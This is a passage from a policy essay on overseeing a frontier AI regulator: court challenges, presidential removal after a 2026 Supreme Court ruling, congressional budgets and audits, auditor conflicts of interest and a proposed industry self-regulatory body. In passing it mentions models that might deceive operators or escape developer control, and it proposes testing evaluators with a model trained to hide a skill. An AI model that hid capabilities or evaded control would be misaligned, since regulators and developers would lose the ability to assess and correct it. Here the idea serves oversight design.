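A large organisation can sometimes establish standing through statistics. In 2006 a federal appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide. The rule gave each person a lifetime risk of skin cancer of roughly 1 in 200,000, and the group had nearly 500,000 members. If the cases are independent, the probability that at least one member develops cancer is:

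1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^500,000 ≈ 92 percent

This reasoning fails for an AI catastrophe, which would hurt a great many people at once or nobody. If an approval creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would hurt every member of the group, recruiting more members doesn't raise the chance that at least one is hurt. The US Supreme Court has also been less receptive to statistical arguments since 2009. Rival developers may be best placed to challenge a lenient approval, because courts often accept lost sales as an injury, but those developers might have little interest in the public's safety.

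A licensing law can let outsiders take part and still leave them unable to sue. In 2025 the US Supreme Court rejected challenges by Texas and a land company to a licence for storing nuclear waste in the state, because neither was a formal party to the licensing proceeding. Texas had only submitted comments, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused to let the company join. An AI law that invited public comments but admitted only developers as parties would probably produce the same result.

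Challenging a regulator that does nothing is harder still. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the FDA to stop states from using certain drugs for lethal injections because it had not approved them for that purpose. The FDA declined. The US Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, because an agency must choose how to spend its limited resources. Congress can overcome this presumption by specifying when the agency must act.

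Someone could at least try to challenge an approval under the MONITOR Act. But if the SAFE AI Act allowed but did not require the Commerce Secretary to block dangerous releases, a decision not to block a model would probably be presumed unreviewable under *Chaney*. State law may allow more challenges, because federal limits on standing do not bind state courts, and California's courts sometimes let citizens without a personal injury seek an order that makes officials perform a clear public duty.

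### Whether officials lean towards yes or no

An official who wanted to stay out of court would lean towards approval, but one who feared blame for a disaster would lean towards refusal. FDA officials have good reason to lean towards refusal. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide. President Kennedy gave her a medal after doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Drug companies also rarely sue the FDA over a refusal, because they will need its officials' goodwill for their next drug. An AI regulator might face few lawsuits for the same reason, since it would deal with only about five developers, each returning with several models a year.

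Aviation provides evidence on the other side. The prospect of blame did not make officials cautious enough after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. The Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a repair the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it issued instructions to pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash in March 2019 brought the total deaths to 346.

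Daniel Carpenter's *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease received more press coverage and the groups representing its patients were richer. Officials seem to respond to people who can complain now. An AI regulator would regularly hear from developers, their customers and politicians worried about China, but not from the victims of a future catastrophe, who would not yet know who they were. It would probably lean towards approval before the first disaster, especially if its officials expected to leave before anything went wrong. After a disaster it might become too strict. Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

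### The president's power to dismiss

In June 2026, the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) greatly reduced Congress's power to protect regulators from dismissal by the president. The Federal Trade Commission has five members who serve seven-year terms, and a 1914 law let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed both Democratic members, including Rebecca Slaughter. He did not accuse them of misconduct, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

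The Court held 6–3 that the protection was unconstitutional, and overruled the 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to remove at will the officials who use it on his behalf. Roberts pointed to the commission's powers to write binding rules, decide cases against companies itself and sue them in federal court. A body that licensed frontier AI would almost certainly have similar powers.

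More than two dozen other agencies have similar protections against dismissal, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner* (2026). In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies that would probably come under the president's control. The ruling makes little difference to the three leading AI bills, because they would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary the president could already dismiss. But it removes the obvious alternative, an AI commission whose members are protected from dismissal.

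The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Slaughter* the Court left its status open, saying it may follow the distinct tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. On the same day, five of the nine justices upheld the governors' protection against removal without cause, in a case about Trump's attempt to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), they required the president to give a governor notice and a chance to answer the charges before removing her. They did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause to dismiss Cook.

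Supporters of an independent AI regulator cannot easily claim this exception, even if they model the body closely on a central bank, because the justices relied on the early history of American banking and the founding generation had nothing like an AI licensor. Sotomayor agreed that some functions need protection from political interference but saw no reason to protect only monetary policy. Her objection is strong as a matter of policy, because a government could abuse power over AI models at least as easily as power over interest rates.

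Congress may still be able to protect the leaders of a body that only investigates from dismissal. The majority accepted that Congress can create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and cited an earlier case that distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. An AI testing centre that reported to Congress might therefore have protected leaders, while a removable official decided whether to block models. The boundary is uncertain, since Sotomayor's list of agencies at risk included the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents.

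### Dismissal and democracy

The democratic argument for removal is that voters need to know whom to blame. Roberts cited Alexander Hamilton's warning that several people sharing executive power can hide their faults behind one another. If a protected commission approved a model that caused a disaster, the president could blame the commissioners, the commissioners could blame one another, and voters could remove none of the commissioners. Roberts also argued that independent agencies do not escape politics, because they often become more dependent on Congress. The democratic argument is especially strong for frontier AI, where somebody has to decide how much risk the whole population should bear.

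But a presidential election is a crude way to judge a licensing decision, because voters choose a president once every four years on everything from taxes to war, and a president in a second term cannot run again. Sotomayor also warned that presidents with this power could use agencies to attack their enemies and grant favours to allies. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shared some of this concern. He wrote that a business the president's party disliked might escape one agency's investigation, only to face a hostile rule from a second and charges before a third.

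Both arguments are partly right, but they concern different decisions. Elected politicians should choose how much risk to accept, as Paul Tucker argues about financial stability. But whether a developer's filters are found to have failed 7 percent of the time should not depend on whether the president likes the developer. Before *Slaughter*, Congress could have set the level of risk in law and left such findings to officials protected from dismissal. It can still set the level, but a president can now dismiss the official who applies it for reaching an unwelcome answer. The ruling may also affect lower officials and civil servants, who would do most of the testing. The justices left that question open, but the law professor Gillian Metzger thought the ruling's language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, according to the ABA Journal.

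The European Parliament can dismiss the whole European Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it cannot dismiss the individual officials responsible for a bad decision about a model. In July 2025, a motion to remove the Commission failed by 175 votes to 360. Members would be very unlikely to remove the entire Commission over a single AI approval.

### What Congress can still do

In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one chamber of Congress cancel an agency's decision, so Congress can now reverse an AI approval only by passing a law that the president signs or by overriding a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

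The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the options Congress still has. Congress could take powers back from agencies, require Senate approval for more officials, or set procedures that an agency must follow before acting. It could also require a minimum number of members to be present for a vote, or more than a bare majority to approve a decision.

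A voting rule might prevent a president from controlling an AI commission by dismissing its members. Suppose the law gives the president's party three of five seats but requires four votes to grant a licence or issue an order. If the president dismissed both members of the other party, the remaining three would have too few votes to do either. This would stop all new releases if the law required a licence for each one, but would stop none if the commission could only block models.

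A board that lacks a quorum can be paralyzed for years. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had no quorum from January 2017 until March 2022 and built up a backlog of about 3,800 cases. A frontier AI law would need some way to handle urgent dangers during such a gap.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, as Lau and colleagues reported, while Trump remains president. Democratic committee chairs will be able to summon officials and subpoena documents, including the model-review framework that the administration has declined to publish. The Senate will be able to reject Trump's nominees. But Trump can veto Democratic bills, and his administration can resist subpoenas in court. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after the administration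 had changed. Developers would release several generations of frontier models during a dispute of that length.

### Budgets and audits

Committees also control most agencies' money. The House draft would authorise spending $100 million a year on CAISI, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriation. Control of funding lets members enforce their priorities every year, but a budget cut is a poor punishment for lax regulation, because a body that had missed dangers would probably miss more of them with less money.

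Congress can no longer protect the regulator's head from dismissal, but it could protect the regulator's funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, and the US Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. Secure funding is of little use, however, if the head does not request it. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had just installed, requested no money for the next quarter.

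Inspectors general work inside departments and can obtain documents that committees may spend years fighting for. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff prepared an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for a safety inspection by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait, and the commission let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely out of concern for the owner's finances. A court would probably never have learned this, because the commission agreed to the delay and nobody had a refusal to challenge.

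Inspectors general are themselves vulnerable to dismissal. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so the president cannot control its audits in the same way. It cannot give agencies orders, but it can test how well they work. In 2007 its investigators invented a company and obtained a genuine nuclear-materials licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 28 days, using little more than a mailbox, a telephone and a fax machine. They then altered the licence and arranged to buy enough radioactive material for a dirty bomb. The office tried again several years later with three invented companies, and one obtained a licence.

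Auditors could test an AI regulator in a similar way. They could give its evaluators a model trained to hide a harmless but detectable skill, or submit a safety case with a deliberate gap, and record whether the staff noticed. The results would be much better evidence of competence than the director's assurance at a hearing that the regulator's tests were rigorous.

### Matching the question to the forum

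| Forum | What it can judge well | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Legality: whether the regulator had the power, followed the procedure and gave reasons | Forecasts of what a model will do; approvals that nobody can challenge |
| Audit offices and inspectors general | Competence: whether staff found planted faults, checked evidence and resisted pressure | How much risk the public should accept |
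| Legislative committees | Priorities: the balance between risk, delay and cost | Technical details; disputes that officials can prolong |
| President or responsible minister | Priorities, and the regulator's general performance | Fair treatment of a developer the government dislikes |

The regulator's results are the hardest thing for any overseer to judge, because years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that its decisions were sound. An audit office could come closest by comparing the predictions behind each approval with what happened, without relying on the regulator's review. A committee could then ask the regulator's officials why a prediction was wrong and whether other approvals relied on the same assumption.

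## Who checks and pays the auditors

When a committee asks officials why a prediction failed, they may answer that they relied on a private auditor. The MONITOR Act, Illinois's law and the White House Accord all depend on outside assessors, and a developer that hires its own assessor can replace one whose findings it dislikes.

### The price of an unwelcome finding

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $5 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the client for five years. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, so softening the report is worth about 0.4 × $25 million, or $10 million. The auditor also risks exposure. Softening the finding loses money on average if:

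*q* × *L* > *p* × *B*

An auditor has a financial reason not to soften a finding only if the expected loss from being exposed is larger than the expected loss of business from reporting the finding in full. The expected loss of business is the extra chance of losing the client multiplied by the value of the client's future business. If that is $10 million, and there is a 2 percent chance that someone exposes the softened finding, exposure has to cost the auditor more than $500 million. If the auditor also makes $20 million a year from consulting for the same developer, the expected loss of business rises to $50 million, and exposure has to cost more than $2.5 billion.

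Many auditors would report honestly even at a loss, and none could know these figures precisely. But a government can change several terms in the inequality. It can stop the developer from choosing its auditor, which brings *p* close to zero, or forbid the consulting, which reduces *B*. It can also repeat part of the auditor's work. If that raises *q* to 25 percent, a penalty of just over $200 million is enough to deter even the auditor with the consulting business.

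Reputation is supposed to supply much of *L*. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. Andersen had spent almost 90 years building its reputation, but that didn't stop it from approving the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

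A developer that pays for an audit can also influence its scope and publicity. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the hiring-software company HireVue, which controlled how the public learned of a consultancy's audit of its product. It also cites the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a test method it attributed to a civil-liberties organisation. The test did not address the main complaint against Clearview, which was about where it got people's photographs.

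### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. A court had ordered the most polluting plants to undergo yearly environmental audits, and each plant hired its own auditor. In 2009, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan began a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

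In the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of the plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured honestly. Across all the pollutants, these auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 percent of cases. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, which implies a rate of around 6 percent.

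Some auditors worked under both systems during the trial and reported more truthfully at plants in the new one. This suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

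The trial tested several changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks or central payment. The result is also harder to apply to frontier AI. An engineer can check a pollution audit by taking a second reading in the chimney, which most people will accept as the truth, but there is no comparable way to measure the probability that a model will escape its developer's control.

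The market for AI audits is also much smaller. Gujarat's regulator had hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors, but only about five companies train frontier models, and few organisations can assess them. Random assignment might send a biosecurity specialist to investigate whether a model deceives its operators. If only two evaluators are qualified for a job, each will expect to audit the same developer again soon, even if someone else assigns the work.

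A public body could still choose an evaluator suited to each task and pay it from a levy on developers, which would remove the developer's choice without a lottery. Back-checks would also have to work differently, because checking one in five audits in a market with five developers would mean about one check a year. Repeating part of every audit would be more useful. If an auditor reports 100 test results and ten are wrong, an inspector who repeats 20 at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one error.

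No large experiment has tested central assignment in such a concentrated market. Congress came close to trying it with credit-rating agencies, which companies pay to judge how likely their bonds are to default. After the agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 crisis, the US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign agencies to some new securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, never adopted the idea.

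### Accenture and Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, four times what the House draft would authorise for CAISI.

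Anthropic acknowledged the funding problem. It said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It also argued that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI would help the firm evaluate models. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also evaluate other developers and that Anthropic promised to bring in more evaluators.

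The urgency is a good reason for Anthropic to pay, since no pooled fund existed and creating one could have taken years, but it is a weaker reason to choose a firm with so much other business at stake. The experience Anthropic values comes largely from selling and installing AI systems, which also creates the conflict of interest.

Accenture's relationship with Anthropic became more complicated in October. etailment's *Anthropic-Beratung* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, said that Anthropic was joining the investment firm Hg in a new European consultancy that would place AI engineers inside client companies. Until then, Accenture had mainly done this work for Anthropic. Accenture's shares fell by more than 4 percent. Anthropic would then be Accenture's supplier, client and competitor. Accenture might soften a report to protect its remaining business, and Anthropic could dismiss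 a harsh one as a competitor's retaliation, so even an honest report could be suspected of bias.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the announcement. They wanted no developer to own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment to depend on the findings. A fixed fee from a developer would meet these conditions. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Who Can Say No?*, under which an outside checker should not be paid by the organisation it checks or answer to it, even when working in its building.

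METR comes closer to meeting that test. It says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic expected METR to use its own money. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A funding rule alone cannot remove such ties, though they do not show that METR's findings are wrong. A public list of an evaluator's donors, its staff's former employers and its staff's financial interests in developers would let readers judge its independence.

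### What the states and the Accord require

California and Illinois regulate different parts of the audit market. According to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on these laws, California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not listed in it from offering or conducting AI audits. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits and sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results.

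A registry is useful only if the state checks more than an auditor's name and address, and can remove an auditor that does bad work. The Transparency Coalition's account of the two California laws describes no procedure for removal and no new liability for careless auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would at least have let people report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. SB 813, as first proposed that year, would have gone much further by letting California's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and revoke that approval. A developer with a certificate would have gained protection against some lawsuits.

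That protection would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for audits, but also a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. An injured person might have had nobody to sue. A law that protects certified developers from lawsuits should make certifiers liable for carelessness.

Ordinary law only partly protects outsiders harmed by a careless audit. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors had lost money after relying on a faulty audit. The California Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client, although people whom the auditor meant to influence can sue over careless false statements. Courts may be more willing to compensate people who suffer physical injury, but a legislature that wants auditors to fear such claims would be wise to provide for them in the statute.

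Virginia has not yet created a system for licensing AI auditors. Its HB 797 required a legislative commission to recommend one, so legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. If the states adopt different tests, an auditor that Virginia rejects might still work in Illinois. The states could reduce this problem at little expense by sharing disciplinary records.

The White House Accord leaves more to the developers. The one-page document asks for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). As in an audit against a developer's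 own safety framework, the outsider could confirm that a control works as designed even if the control is weak.

The timetable makes this worse, because a developer could sign a contract with its auditor before deciding what the auditor would check. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but CNA reports that they have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards in place. The board committees also aim to meet by the end of January.

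The government does not appoint a common auditor or specify a test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord also does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but readers can easily confirm the gap from the Accord's wording. She recommends that auditors disclose commercial relationships before starting and submit their work to outside review. For example, an auditor that helped design a safeguard would have to disclose that role before judging whether the safeguard worked.

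The Accord sets no penalties and creates no accreditation that could be withdrawn. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could still bring a case against a developer that advertised an audit it had not commissioned, but it would find it much harder to challenge an audit that was genuine but shallow.

### How other industries oversee their auditors

After Enron, Congress stopped relying on accountants to police one another. In 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit supervised by the SEC and funded by a levy that falls mainly on listed companies. Those companies still pay their auditors, but their independent directors choose the firm, and the law bars that firm from selling them most kinds of consulting. A similar rule for AI would force Accenture to choose between evaluating Anthropic and doing most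 of its other work for the company.

The board inspects the largest accounting firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select individual audits and read the working papers to see whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. They found too little evidence in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The board deliberately selects many risky audits, so these rates do not apply to the profession as a whole. A company's accounts may be correct even if its auditor did too little to check them.

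Each inspection report has a public part that describes the faulty audits without naming the clients. Criticisms of the firm's general quality controls go in a part that stays secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. In 2011 the board published criticisms from its 2007 inspection of Deloitte because it thought the firm had not done enough to fix the problems. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to improve, but for years investors had relied on Deloitte's audits without knowing about the criticisms. A 12-month grace period would be far too long for frontier AI, because a developer might release several models in that time while relying on a bad auditor's reports. Sixty days would be more sensible, with immediate publication if the fault affects a model already in use.

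Some evidence suggests that the inspections improve audits. For years China and several European countries refused to admit the board's inspectors, even though firms there audited companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared those firms with foreign firms the board could inspect. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial.

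The board has also had trouble keeping its inspection plans confidential. The accounting firm KPMG hired some of the board's staff and used them to obtain confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG employees then reviewed and improved the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An AI overseer would face the same danger if staff who knew about upcoming back-checks left to work for evaluators or developers.

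European medical-device rules relied more heavily on private certifiers, and the French breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) exploited those rules. PIP paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its quality system, but filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. Staff hid the industrial silicone before each visit, and the inspectors did not test the implants or examine purchasing records.

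French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants. The purchasing records could have exposed the fraud much earlier, because PIP bought far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. American officials had inspected the factory in 2000 and found serious faults in how PIP made a different type of implant, filled with salt water. They sent PIP a public warning, but the certifier continued to approve the factory.

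In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to investigate only if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements. Victims then had to rely on national courts, which reached conflicting decisions for years. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had been negligent. The firm maintained that PIP had deceived it.

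| Auditor | Who admits it | Who can remove it | What the public sees | Who can penalise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the White House Accord | No accreditation scheme | The developer can end the contract | Nothing guaranteed; reports go to a committee of the developer's board | No one under the Accord; courts under general law |
| US accounting firm | The oversight board | The oversight board or the SEC | Faulty audits without client names; some criticisms only after 12 months | The board, the SEC and courts |
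| European device certifier in PIP's time | National authority | National authority | Certificates, but not inspection reports | National courts, with conflicting results |

Accreditation alone was not enough in the PIP case, where an authority had approved the certifier and could have removed it. The EU now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers and to test samples. An AI auditor similarly needs the power to visit unannounced and compare records that the developer produced for different purposes. For example, the auditor could compare a list of training runs with electricity bills, as an inspector at PIP could have compared silicone purchases with sales.

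Removing a bad auditor can also be difficult when there are few others. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four. In 2005 KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade taxes, and federal prosecutors accepted a $456 million settlement that suspended the criminal case. A conviction could have destroyed the firm and left companies with only three large auditors to choose from. If METR or Accenture became the only qualified evaluator for some kinds of test, a threat to withdraw its accreditation would not be very credible. A regulator could instead ban the people responsible, supervise the evaluator closely for a time or have its own staff repeat the evaluator's work.

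### An industry body under government supervision

Google, Demis Hassabis and the legal writer Mark Thomas propose replacing most of the audit market with a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers and answers to the SEC. In July 2026 the White House was considering a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under Google's plan, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States.

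*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal for an organisation modelled on FINRA. Every company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to join. The organisation's own full-time staff would examine training, internal use and release, and report to its board, so a developer could not choose its examiner. Thomas estimates that good engineers would cost about $1 million a year each, which Congress would not normally let a government agency pay.

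Companies that supply computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas expects this to reduce any single developer's influence over the budget. Congress would set minimum and maximum rates, and the supervising agency would approve the budget. The levy deals with the main problem in the Accenture case, because no developer could cut an examiner's pay after a bad report.

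Developers could still exert influence through the board. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and ten from the industry. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent governors, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. This is meant to produce governors whom both sides respect. But on a board the size of FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate. Candidates known for strictness might never get a seat, even though independent governors held a majority.

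Nguyen and colleagues raise a related worry about "composition drift", in which public representatives' conflicts of interest change over time and move the board away from public priorities. They also compare industry-funded evaluation to the credit-rating agencies before 2008. The levy addresses part of this second concern because developers could not choose or pay their auditors, as bond issuers did with rating agencies. It does not address drift. It would help to require governors to publish their investments and wait several years before working for a developer, and to let the independent governors fill their own vacancies without the industry's consent.

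Nguyen and colleagues prefer to divide the work among separate organisations. They would keep industry money out of defining safety and have public-interest institutions, such as the research organisation RAND, conduct the evaluations. Developers would sign multi-year commitments that tied their funding to access, including access to unreleased models, so they could not quietly withdraw either. This might reduce the industry's influence more than a board with a small independent majority. But it would require several organisations to cooperate, and an overseer might struggle to establish which of them was responsible for missing a danger.

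### Why the government must keep the last word

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts limit how much public power Congress can give to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the whole industry, including competitors who objected. Four years later the Court let private coal boards propose prices, because a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

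Thomas would therefore have the supervising agency approve every rule before it took effect. The agency could also ask for a rule on a particular danger by a deadline, and write its own if the industry's response was inadequate. Without that power, developers could satisfy the law's minimum requirements and then stop writing rules. To prevent political misuse, Thomas would limit the subjects on which the agency could act and require public comment and written reasons. A developer that lost a case could appeal to the organisation's board, then to the agency, and finally to a federal court.

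These safeguards may not be enough for the most serious penalties. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion would effectively end the firm's securities business, and a private body's decision to block a frontier model could be just as drastic. A court might therefore require the government to review such a decision before it took effect, and that delay could be dangerous in an emergency. Thomas would reserve major suspensions and large fines for the agency, which avoids much of the constitutional difficulty, but the agency would need staff who can act quickly.

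Cato objects more broadly that supervision removes the speed and flexibility that make self-regulation attractive. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges to do most of their own policing while the SEC kept its powers in reserve. After failures by the exchanges, Congress expanded the SEC's control in 1975, and the agency now approves many of their rules and reviews their disciplinary decisions. Cato concedes that some of this change was justified. It probably improved accountability, since a public agency has to explain its approvals and a court can review them. But the history weakens the claim that an AI body would remain much faster than a regulator.

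Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency industry funding, higher pay and faster procedures. But he replies that Congress has never given a direct regulator this combination, though it has repeatedly provided it through self-regulatory organisations. He also relies on the board's protection from presidential removal, which Congress can no longer give most regulators. This protection is incomplete because the president can dismiss the head of the agency that approves the board's rules and budget.

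Cato would divide the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject. A cybersecurity evaluator might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and a biology evaluator to the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all the evaluators. The private bodies could set technical standards, test models and recommend changes, but compulsory disclosure, fines and blocking orders would be left to the government or take effect only after prompt government review. This would make the government clearly responsible for coercive decisions, which is a considerable advantage over having one private body write rules, investigate and punish.

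Competition between Cato's evaluators might not raise their standards, however. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that as competition from the rating agency Fitch increased, its two larger rivals gave more favourable ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well. Cato recognises that developers might shop for a lenient evaluator and relies on the federal minimum to prevent it. CAISI would have to run its own tests to check that evaluators meet that minimum, because evaluators competing for developers' business would have little reason to report that they had become too lenient.

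## Whether rules or discretion make such a body easier to hold to account

CAISI could write the federal minimum in Cato's plan as a rule that orders every evaluator to run a particular test and fail any model above a set score, or it could tell evaluators to test thoroughly and use their judgment. A congressional committee could check in an afternoon whether evaluators had followed the rule, but relying on their judgment would work much better for a model that nobody had anticipated. Economists and lawyers have argued about this choice for decades, and researchers have tested parts of the argument.

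### Why officials relent

The best-known argument for rules comes from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), they describe a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain and so plans to build no flood defences there. People foresee that once houses are there, defending them will be worth the cost, so they move in and the government builds the defences. Each decision is sensible when the government makes it, but the result is the one it wanted to avoid. Such a plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that its maker will later have good reason to abandon it.

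A licensing regulator could get into the same position. Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion on safeguards before training a model but cannot add them afterwards. Releasing the model would bring $10 billion in benefits, half of them to the developer. The expected harm would be $1 billion with the safeguards and $8 billion without them. The regulator announces that it will refuse to license any model without them.

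| What happens | Developer's profit | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, then approval | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| No safeguards, then approval | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| No safeguards, then refusal | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose a model is worth $8 billion to society if its developer installs safeguards and $2 billion if it doesn't. An official who judges the finished model on its merits will approve it even without safeguards, because $2 billion is better than nothing. The developer expects this, so it skips the safeguards. If the law required the official to reject a model without safeguards, the developer would install them and society would gain $8 billion.

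A committee would find this failure very hard to detect. In every file the benefits would exceed the harm, so the official could defend each approval. The damage comes from what developers learn to expect, which does not appear in any single file.

But a binding rule helps only if developers believe it will be enforced, and Congress might suspend it to avoid wasting a finished model. An official with discretion can also build a reputation for firmness, since the same few developers return several times a year and would all notice if she refused to license a finished model. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested another remedy for central banks: appointing someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A president could similarly appoint an unusually cautious AI regulator, but since *Slaughter* he could also dismiss her just before she refused a license in an important case.

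### Breaches that anyone can see

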